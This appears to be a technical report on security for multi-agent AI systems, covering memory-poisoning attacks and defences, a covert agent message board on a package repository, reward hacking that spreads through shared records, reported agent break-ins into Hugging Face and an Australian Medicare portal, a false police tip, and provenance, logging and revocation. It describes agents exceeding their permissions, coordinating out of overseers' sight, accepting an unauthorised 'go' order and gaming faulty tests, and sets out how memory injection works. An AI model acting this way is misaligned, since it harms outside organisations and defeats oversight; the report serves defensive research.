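| Defence | Openly harmful | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Checking new records for consistency | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Having a language model judge new records | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Giving unreliable sources less weight at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

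The consistency check at the time of writing prevented about nine-tenths of the openly harmful attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and more than half of those using split or dormant records. Gao and colleagues conclude that such checks have a structural blind spot for split and dormant records, which is a little too strong given these results. Weighing sources at retrieval worked well only against split records, probably because losing one fragment is enough to break the attack.

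When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records and reran the tasks, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. Deletion therefore works if someone knows which records to delete. For split records, that person has to recognise several notes that each look harmless.

### How often the attacks work

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, the best-known early attack of this kind. In its setup, all users of an agent share one memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. The questions lead the agent to reason as if, for example, one patient's records belonged to another. The agent saves this reasoning as an example of a completed task and imitates it when someone later asks about the first patient.

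Dong and colleagues tested this attack on a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all using GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In 98.2% of attempts, the agents saved the reasoning the attacker wanted. They then produced the false reasoning in response to 76.8% of later questions about the target.

Those rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The memories started with four records or none, and each received only 30 or 50 harmless questions alongside 10 or 15 from the attacker. In one of two medical databases, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success from 68.9% to 31.1%, but made little difference in the other database or in the shop. A separate memory for each user would stop the attack, unless the attacker took over somebody's account.

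C2 read Birch's claim on a website, so separate memories would not have kept it out. Dash and colleagues tested this kind of attack, in which an outsider can only place text in documents, emails or web pages that the agent will read. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases. They ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "Followed" is the share of saved records that affected a later session.

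| What the hostile text contains | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A request that takes effect after a certain reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until it enters the summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
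| A false account of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Because both programs used the same model, the difference must come from their design. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. These features help HERMES remember useful things but also make it easier to poison. How other models would behave in either program is unknown.

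Yang and colleagues followed poisoned text for longer. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of them 60 sessions long. Hostile text appears once, in the result of a tool call, and can affect later sessions only through memory. The table gives results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. For the "improved text" column, another model repeatedly revised the hostile text to suit the memory system. The last column comes from different sequences, which mixed all four kinds of task and began with a memory of about 48 earlier conversations.

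| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, improved text | Later tasks affected, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

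The text was usually stored successfully. In A-MEM, nearly 90% of later sessions retrieved it, but the agent followed it in fewer than a quarter of those sessions. The improved text roughly doubled that share and also spread further. In 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved the improved text, at least one of the retrieved records was a later copy, so deleting the original would often have left a copy behind.

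A long history weakened the attack in every system, probably because more records could be retrieved instead of the poisoned one. Low rates per task can still add up. For Memora, the attack affected 5.3% of tasks, which was enough to affect 45.2% of runs at least once.

The attack success rates in these papers range from zero, for Letta after a long history, to 98.9%, for Dong and colleagues' shopping agent with GPT-4o. The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Dong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues ask questions that should bring up the planted records, while Yang and colleagues count every later task, including many unrelated to those records. A fuller memory weakened the attack in all five of Yang and colleagues' systems but in only one of the three settings that Dong and colleagues examined.

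The results are a poor guide to which memory system to buy. Gao and colleagues found that breaking text into facts gave the most protection. Mem0 does this, and the basic text affected only 7.9% of its tasks, but the improved text affected 21.0%. Letta had the highest rate with the improved text and the lowest after a long history. None of the papers tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may resist better.

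### Filters, signatures and a certified defence

Checking for hostile text before an agent saves it stops only some attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. A false statement about a supplier can look exactly like a true one, so a filter that reads only the text has little evidence to tell them apart.

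Saving less is simpler and probably more reliable. The purchasing agents could share only scores and prices, in numeric columns, with no shared notes. An attacker might still get a false price into the table, but a number between 0 and 100 can't contain an instruction. The company would lose any useful observations the agents might have written down.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, offers a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Its first part uses HMAC, the function behind macaroons, to sign every record that arrives through the approved route:

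tag = HMAC(K, content ‖ session ‖ time)

Here ‖ means joining the items, and K is a secret key that only the server holds. At retrieval, the system ignores records without a valid tag. When an attacker could write to the database but did not have the key, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 93–100% to zero.

The tag shows that a record came through the approved route, not that its content is true. C2 saved Birch's claim in the normal way, so the server would have signed it. For such cases, Sharma adds random sampling and a vote:

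1. The system retrieves the 20 signed records that best match the question.
2. It picks five of them at random and has the model answer from those five alone. It does this five times, with a new selection each time.
3. Another language model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
4. The system returns an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 records is poisoned, each selection has a 5/20 = 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five selections include it is

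10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

Even if the model follows the poisoned record every time it appears, the attack should succeed no more often than this. In 450 trials, it succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also ran 150 trials in which the attacker could only talk to the agent, which then wrote the poisoned record itself. In those trials, the defence reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

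The guarantee assumes that the attacker gets very few records into the selection. The bound rises to 40.2% with two poisoned records among the 20, and to 68.4% with three. In a small memory with ten genuine records and three poisoned ones, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. Someone who can plant one record can usually plant several, so the defence also needs strict limits on how much each user or agent may write. Agents may also copy the poisoned record without further effort by the attacker, which makes the defence harder.

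The proof also assumes that a malicious answer needs three of the five votes to win, but the procedure picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither. The judge is a larger concern because every question in the tests had a known correct answer and a known malicious one. A real company would rarely have such a list, and if a judge could reliably recognise malicious answers without one, the system could discard them and would not need a vote.

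The defence requires ten model calls per question instead of one, and correct answers to harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. A simpler method, which compares the agent's answer with one given without memory, let through 3.8% of the same one-record attacks but has no guarantee. Signing seems worth adopting because it adds little overhead and stops anyone who gets into the database from adding records unnoticed, but the case for the vote is weaker. Sharma leaves for future work any system in which one agent writes to another's memory, so the guarantee does not yet cover the purchasing agents.

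### OpenAI's agents and the package repository

Agents can also steer one another through stored text when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training and testing used a software repository as a message board. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work in isolation, but they had access to the repository, an OpenAI-hosted service called Artifactory, so that they could install software packages. Some agents found that they could also write files there, and agents in other runs could read them.

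| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent that lacks a file for its task leaves a note asking whether others have it |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices an agent using the board |
| July 4 | Heavy use by agents causes the repository to fail |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, and its repairs later clear the board |
| July 8 | Agents have set up a new board in the repository |

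According to Willison, other agents found the early notes while browsing the repository's file listings and began to reply. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period it examined. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

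OpenAI unintentionally deleted the board's messages in July while repairing the repository. The people in charge of the response did not know the board existed, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff had traced an alert to it on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

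The repairs removed the messages, but agents could still leave new ones and still had reasons to. Many were stuck on security tests. Of the 898 tests in the set, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those made up 93% of the tests that agents discussed on the board during the Hugging Face incident. A new board appeared within about three days of the first one's removal.

The messages also changed what some agents treated as permitted. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not call for it. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted a "go" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorization and went ahead. Some other agents read the board, concluded that the activity was wrong and refused to join in.

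The repository would not have been on any list of memory systems, because nobody had designed it as one. OpenAI found that agents often began communicating this way when one left a note for its own later use and others discovered it. An organisation that wants to know how its agents might influence one another therefore has to list every place where one agent can write and another can read, whatever the place is for.

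Giving agents read-only access to the repository, or giving each run a separate copy, would have removed this channel. OpenAI is now isolating such work more strictly and training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Isolation is more dependable because it does not rely on each of 1,200 agents making the right decision.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The OpenAI case shows that agents may act on notes other agents leave behind, but an incident cannot show how much of their behaviour the notes caused. Vaid (2026) tested this directly in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work.

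Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code and failed, or reported the fault, while cheating agents made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which were usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

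Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Of its agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' permissions and instructions against cheating were the same in both cases, so a permissions check would have found no difference.

The label explains part of the effect. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Marking a record as bad therefore doesn't reliably stop later agents from copying it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats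 from the record would stop the spread. Until someone does, removing them seems safer than labeling them.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the cheat was already labelled as accepted there. A system should therefore check work properly before marking it as accepted, for example with tests that the agents cannot see.

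Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission had a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

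Agents did not always keep cheating on later problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy way to limit the spread of cheating, as long as the new agent does not receive the old record.

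Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat made every OpenAI model tested more likely to cheat, though to different degrees. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the task.

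All the problems were programming tasks with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Similar shortcuts could appear in other shared data. If D cannot find a price one night and enters a guess, and the table marks the row as complete, the next agent with a missing price has an example to follow.

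## Working out afterwards which agent made what

On 2 March, the purchasing manager asks P to compare suppliers, and C2 saves D to refresh the prices every night. On 15 September, a buyer notices that Birch has a score of 91 out of 100 for its current prices in supplier_scores, although it has just charged far more than its rivals. The score should be 58. P, C1 and C2 finished more than six months ago, the manager has left, and D has run 197 times. To correct the score and any related errors, the company has to find out where the 91 came from.

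### Logs, provenance, attribution and explanation

An "audit trail" can mean any of four things, and a company that has one of them may lack the others.

| Term | Meaning | For Birch's score |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A record of events in order of time | At 02:00:14, an account changed Birch's row |
| Provenance | The record of which agent made an artifact, from what data and on whose authority | D calculated the score from Birch's online price list, following a definition that C2 wrote |
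| Attribution | A finding about which agent and which person are responsible | C2 chose the wrong price list, and the head of purchasing approved D |
| Explanation | An account of why the agent acted as it did | C2 overlooked a line saying that delivery costs extra |

A complete log can still lack provenance. It may show that D opened Birch's price list at 02:00:09 and wrote a score five seconds later, but D may have opened thirty other pages that night, and the log does not record which pages the score was based on. Attribution also requires judgement, because several agents and people contributed to the row and someone has to decide whose contribution was the mistake.

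The hardest thing to find out is why C2 chose that price list. An investigator could give the same task to a new copy of C2 and ask for its reasons, but the copy would have no record of the original run. Reasoning that C2 wrote down at the time is better evidence, although a model may leave out what actually influenced it. A more reliable method is to rerun C2 several times with one thing changed, such as a more prominent note about delivery, and check whether it still picks the same price list.

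### Where the trail ends with a shared account

Suppose all four agents log in to the database through one service account, purchasing_svc. The investigator proceeds as follows.

1. The row's written_by column contains "purchasing_svc".
2. The database log shows that purchasing_svc changed the score at 02:00:14, from one of the company's own servers.
3. Four agents and some older purchasing software all use that account.

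The investigator can trace the row only as far as the login. The time of the write suggests a scheduled job, so the investigator may look through the server's schedule, find D and guess correctly that D wrote the row. But D's definition is a file that also belongs to purchasing_svc, and it would look the same if P, C1 or the older software had created it. No record links the file to C2, or C2 to P and the manager.

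The company can still correct the score and D's definition, but it can't find out whether C2 misread other price lists or whether C2 saved other agents that day.

### The same row with a recorded delegation chain

Now suppose each agent has its own identity and the harness records every delegation.

| Record | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|
| The row in supplier_scores | D wrote the score in run 197 |
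| D's run 197 | D followed version 1 of its definition and read Birch's online price list |
| Version 1 of D's definition | C2 wrote it on 2 March and chose that price list; the head of purchasing approved it |
| C2's run | P had asked for "current prices, including delivery" |
| P's run | The manager had asked for a comparison of total costs |

P's message shows that the instruction about delivery reached C2 intact, so the cause was a model error by C2, not authorization drift. The investigator can also list everything else C2 made.

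The record of who gave an agent its permissions is different from the record of which agent created it. The head of purchasing granted D's lasting access, so D's token can be traced back to that person and need not include C2. An investigator who followed only the token would learn who had allowed D to write to the table, but not which agent had told it to use the wrong price list. Entra's log would not help, because it lists only the template as D's creator.

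### What to record at each step

To make the second investigation possible, the harness needs to record the following while the agents work:

- When one agent delegates to another, it records both identities, the full message, the permissions granted and the time.
- When an agent reads something, it records the source and keeps a copy, because Birch may change its price list before anyone investigates.
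- When an agent saves another agent, it records the exact definition, the run that produced it and the person who approved it.
- When a saved agent runs, it records the run number, the version of the definition, and the model and tools in use.
- When an agent writes data, it records the old and new values, the run, and the items the agent used.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general model for such records in 2013, called PROV. It distinguishes *entities*, such as a row or a file, from *activities*, such as a run. It also has *agents*, which in PROV can be people and organisations as well as software. A slightly shortened PROV record of Birch's score would look like this:

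```
wasGeneratedBy(birch_score, D_run_197)
used(D_run_197, birch_price_list)
wasDerivedFrom(birch_score, birch_price_list)
wasAssociatedWith(D_run_197, D, D_definition)
wasGeneratedBy(D_definition, C2_run)
wasAssociatedWith(C2_run, C2)
actedOnBehalfOf(C2, P)
actedOnBehalfOf(P, manager)
```

The fourth line means that D carried out the run and followed D_definition as its plan. A program can start from birch_score and follow these statements to the manager. The definition connects D's run to C2's, which took place months earlier. Without a record of where the definition came from, the program could trace birch_score only as far as D.

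PROV standardises the record's format, but somebody still has to collect the information. Many companies already collect some of it with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A *trace* covers one request from start to finish and consists of *spans*, one for each operation. Each span carries its own identifier and that of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent and running a tool. A trace of the supplier comparison could therefore show that P started C2 and that C2 created D.

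However, the conventions leave out message text by default because it may be confidential. The trace would then lack P's request for prices "including delivery", which the investigator needs to tell a model error from drift.

D also starts a new trace every night. OpenTelemetry lets developers link a span to another trace, but the harness would have to save the identifier of C2's trace with D's definition and add the link each time D runs. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps one in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it has discarded the only trace in which C2 created D. Sampling works well for measuring speed, but a company should keep every trace in which an agent creates something lasting.

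### Making changes to a log visible

Logs must lie outside anything that agents can write to, because an agent that made a mistake or obeyed an attacker could otherwise change or delete the evidence. An administrator or intruder might still alter them, and a tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same string. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

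h₁ = H(entry₁)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 3, then h₃ and every later hash no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor holds h₅₀₀, they can detect whether anyone has altered or removed any of the first 500 entries. The intruder can still rewrite entry 501 onwards undetected until the company sends the next hash.

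To check a single entry in a simple hash chain, the auditor may have to recalculate many hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. For a log with a million entries, the auditor needs only about 20 hashes to check that an entry is in the log.

Neither method shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. If the harness logged C2's work under P's name, the hashes would preserve that error.

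### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Even a complete record may take a person hours to read, so researchers have tried using language models to read it instead. They call the task failure attribution. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines the answer as the agent responsible and the step at which it introduced the failure.

The usual starting point is the Who&When dataset. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built it from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The paper compares three methods for identifying these with a model: giving it the whole log at once, taking it through the log one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the error.

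The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, but the step responsible in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The models tested included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, and current models would probably do better.

Much of the work published in 2026 reconsiders what counts as the right answer. In Birch's case, the error became visible when D wrote the score. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the step where an error becomes visible only as a starting point. Its method traces the earlier errors that led to that step, including errors that persist while agents repeat a loop, and then tests which of them was decisive.

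Several definitions would attribute the error to C2. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the step whose correction would have produced the right result or, if no single correction is enough, the one whose correction would have reduced the failure most. If C2 had chosen the right price list, D would have calculated the right score. D would not be blamed under *VerifyMAS* (2026) either, because it tells the model not to blame an agent that only followed another's faulty instructions.

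But suppose P was responsible for checking D's definition before C2 saved it. The rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) would then attribute the failure to P, because the system could still have recovered until P missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects a single right answer in favor of a set of plausible steps, each with a reason.

The answer "C2" could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another, so a company should not compare accuracy figures from different benchmarks. A set of answers seems most useful in practice, because the company would want to both correct the price list and improve P's checks.

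These definitions also depend on much of what the company lacked in the first investigation. *DCFA* and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* both assume that every log entry names the agent behind it, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also assumes that only one component acts at a time. With a shared account, the names are missing, and C1 and C2 may well have worked in parallel. The definitions also don't identify a responsible person. For that, the company needs its record of who requested and approved each agent.

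### TrajectoryDB, a proposed database for agent runs

Zheng and Yang (2027) argue in *TrajectoryDB* that existing databases are poorly suited to storing the full history of an agent's work, including its messages, tool calls and results, which they call a *trajectory*. Researchers usually keep trajectories in plain files and write a new program for each analysis. Memory systems store what an agent learned but usually not its full connection to the original run. Security logs hold individual events, so an investigator may have to work out from shared text or timing which events belong together.

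The problem gets worse when a harness shortens an agent's context. Suppose C2 reads so many pages that its harness replaces P's message with a summary that omits "including delivery". A log of C2's later requests would not contain that instruction. The investigator would need the text from before the summary, and a record of which summary replaced it.

Zheng and Yang found that this kind of change is common. In a month of data from the free language model service they run, 80% of sessions altered their earlier context, for example by summarising it or cutting long tool results. Requests from one session could be hours or days apart, and a few sessions lasted for weeks, so a system can't assume that a quiet session has ended. Users of a free service may not be typical of companies, but D's nightly runs would cause the same difficulty.

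Their design, TrajectoryDB, would store the tree of parent and child agents directly. It would let an investigator reconstruct what a model had in its context at any step, and search by meaning as well as by exact words. If a language model judged that C2 had made the error, the database would keep that judgement with the evidence and criterion behind it and a record of which model made it. Somebody could then check the judgement, or repeat it with a better model.

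Storage is a serious obstacle because each request to a model usually repeats the whole conversation so far. Zheng and Yang calculate that a data centre with a million fully used Nvidia H100 chips would need to store about 35 petabytes (35 million gigabytes) of text a day to keep every input and output in full. Much of this text is repeated, and a general-purpose compression program shrank their own data to a twentieth of its size, but PostgreSQL's built-in compression reduced it by less than half.

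TrajectoryDB is only a proposal, which Zheng and Yang call a "vision", and their paper leaves many design questions open, such as how to keep the database fast enough while it reconstructs the links between requests. A company can get some of the benefit today if its harness writes the parent's identifier into every record. Any store of complete trajectories would also contain the confidential invoices that C1 read, so it would need access rules at least as strict as those for the invoices.

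### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

Even a good record is of little use until somebody looks at it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was assigned to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

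| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

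OpenAI had records of the agent's actions but found the breach only in a review of "billions" of runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Better logging alone would not have shortened that part of the delay, but an alarm triggered by the agent's actions might have. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the activity.

Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI waited for the next 29 days because it wanted to give the government a full account. The company later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

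The account OpenAI gave after the delay was also inaccurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But the company's statement from later that month, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to change its passwords. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

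OpenAI also sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

In the second case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

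The website had therefore logged the event correctly, but the police did not know that an AI model had sent the tip. Only Anthropic's records could connect it to Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the effects of the known cases as minimal. That is fair for a tip nobody acted on, but a more convincing one might have taken up detectives' time during those 81 days.

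Searching old records is also expensive and error-prone. Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity. Zheng and Yang's hypothetical data centre would produce that much text in less than a day and a half.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found it in August, when they came across more transcripts of tests with internet access while collecting transcripts for METR.

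Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The company had originally made the mistake of searching only where it expected to find something, which would have been easier to avoid with a record of which runs actually had internet access.

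### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some logging compulsory, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
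- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can be both its provider and its deployer.

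As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so a company should check the current text before relying on the original dates.

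The supplier comparison is probably not high-risk, because it ranks companies for an ordinary purchase. If the same four agents ranked job applicants, the duties would cover them. Even then, Article 12 describes what the logs should be useful for but does not expressly require a record of which agent created which. A company could log every event under one shared account and argue that it had complied, although an investigator could trace events only to that account and not to individual agents.

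The six-month minimum is also too short for saved agents. C2 created D on 2 March, so a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted C2's on 2 September, 13 days before the buyer noticed the wrong score. Anthropic's fourth incident also took more than six months to come to light. A company should keep the record of how D was created for at least as long as D or any data it wrote still exists.

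## Revoking agents and deleting what they created

Once the company has traced Birch's wrong score to D, it can withdraw D's permission within minutes. But the score of 91 stays in the table, and any orders that buyers placed because of it still stand. The fourth premise, that the effects of a permission end when the permission does, already failed when C2's note remained after C2 was gone. Stopping an agent and undoing its work take separate steps, and some of its work cannot be undone.

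### Expiry, revocation, shutdown, deletion and rollback

| Step | What happens | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A permission ends at a time fixed in advance | Everything the agent did before then |
| Revocation | Someone withdraws a permission early | Requests that a service has already accepted |
| Shutdown | The agent's program stops running | Credentials, scheduled jobs and queued requests |
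| Deletion | Someone removes an artifact | Copies of it, and anything made from it |
| Rollback | Someone reverses an action | Whatever other people and agents did in the meantime |

Stopping P's program does not revoke P's token, which still works for anyone who has a copy. The shutdown may also be incomplete. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. An email could still go out after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Khan proposes an enforcement point that refuses actions from cancelled runs. In the tests, it blocked every violation, provided that no action could bypass it.

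### What stops when an administrator revokes P

Suppose an administrator revokes P's permission at 3 p.m. on 2 March. C1 is still reading invoices, and C2 has just saved D. The outcome depends on whether revocation cascades, meaning it also cancels the permissions P passed on.

| Item | Without a cascade | With a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| P's token | Stops | Stops |
| C1's and C2's tokens | Work until they expire | Stop |
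| D, if its permission came from C2 | Keeps its access | Loses its access |
| D, if it has its own credential | Keeps its access | Keeps its access |
| The nightly job | Starts D every night | Starts D every night, even if D can no longer log in |
| Rows in supplier_scores | Remain | Remain |
| Copies in branches and backups | Remain | Remain |

If the head of purchasing approved D separately, D should probably keep its access after a routine decision to end P's task. But if the administrator revoked P because a hostile web page had hijacked it, D is suspect too. D's credential does not show its connection to P, so the administrator needs the record that P created C2 and C2 created D.

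Requests already in transit can also take effect after an agent's access is revoked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that has queued a message and reserved something with an outside provider. The administrator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees its program exit. A worker elsewhere then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

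Zhu and Wang propose a stricter procedure:

1. The system stops issuing permissions under the old authorization.
2. Every service that can carry out an action sets up a barrier against requests that rely on that authorization.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its barrier went up and which messages are still on their way.
4. The system reports that the authorization has ended, that it has not, or that the outcome is unknown.

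In the tests, an action that was already scheduled still ran in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one case that stopped new permissions but had no barrier. The barrier blocked the action in both cases that used it. All 17 test cases ran on a local system without outside providers, so they support the logic but do not show that real providers would cooperate. If a provider cannot report its state, the result is "unknown", which is still more useful to an administrator than a cancellation message that looks like success.

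### How revocation spreads down a chain

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to revoke an OAuth token. A server must be able to revoke refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, and should be able to revoke access tokens. Whether revoking one token also revokes related ones depends largely on the server's policy. With Token Exchange, P's and C1's tokens are not linked by default, so the company has to build cascading revocation itself. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does this, and it refused a child's token after they revoked the parent's.

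A cascade can also revoke too much. Each agent has one creator, but several agents may delegate work to it. Suppose Q, an agent in the finance department, also uses C1 to read invoices. If revoking P shuts off C1 completely, Q's work fails even though nobody withdrew Q's permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, therefore revoke a single delegation instead of an agent and everything below it. Let G be the graph of delegations and e the one that the administrator withdraws. The agents that should lose access are those that a trusted starting point can reach only through e:

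lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

C1 stays active because Q still authorises it, but it must work only within the permission it received from Q. Otherwise, it could still use P's revoked permission.

If the administrator withdraws both delegations to C1 at once, the system has to evaluate the withdrawals together. If it evaluated them separately, it would find each time that C1 still had another parent, and would leave C1 running with no valid permission.

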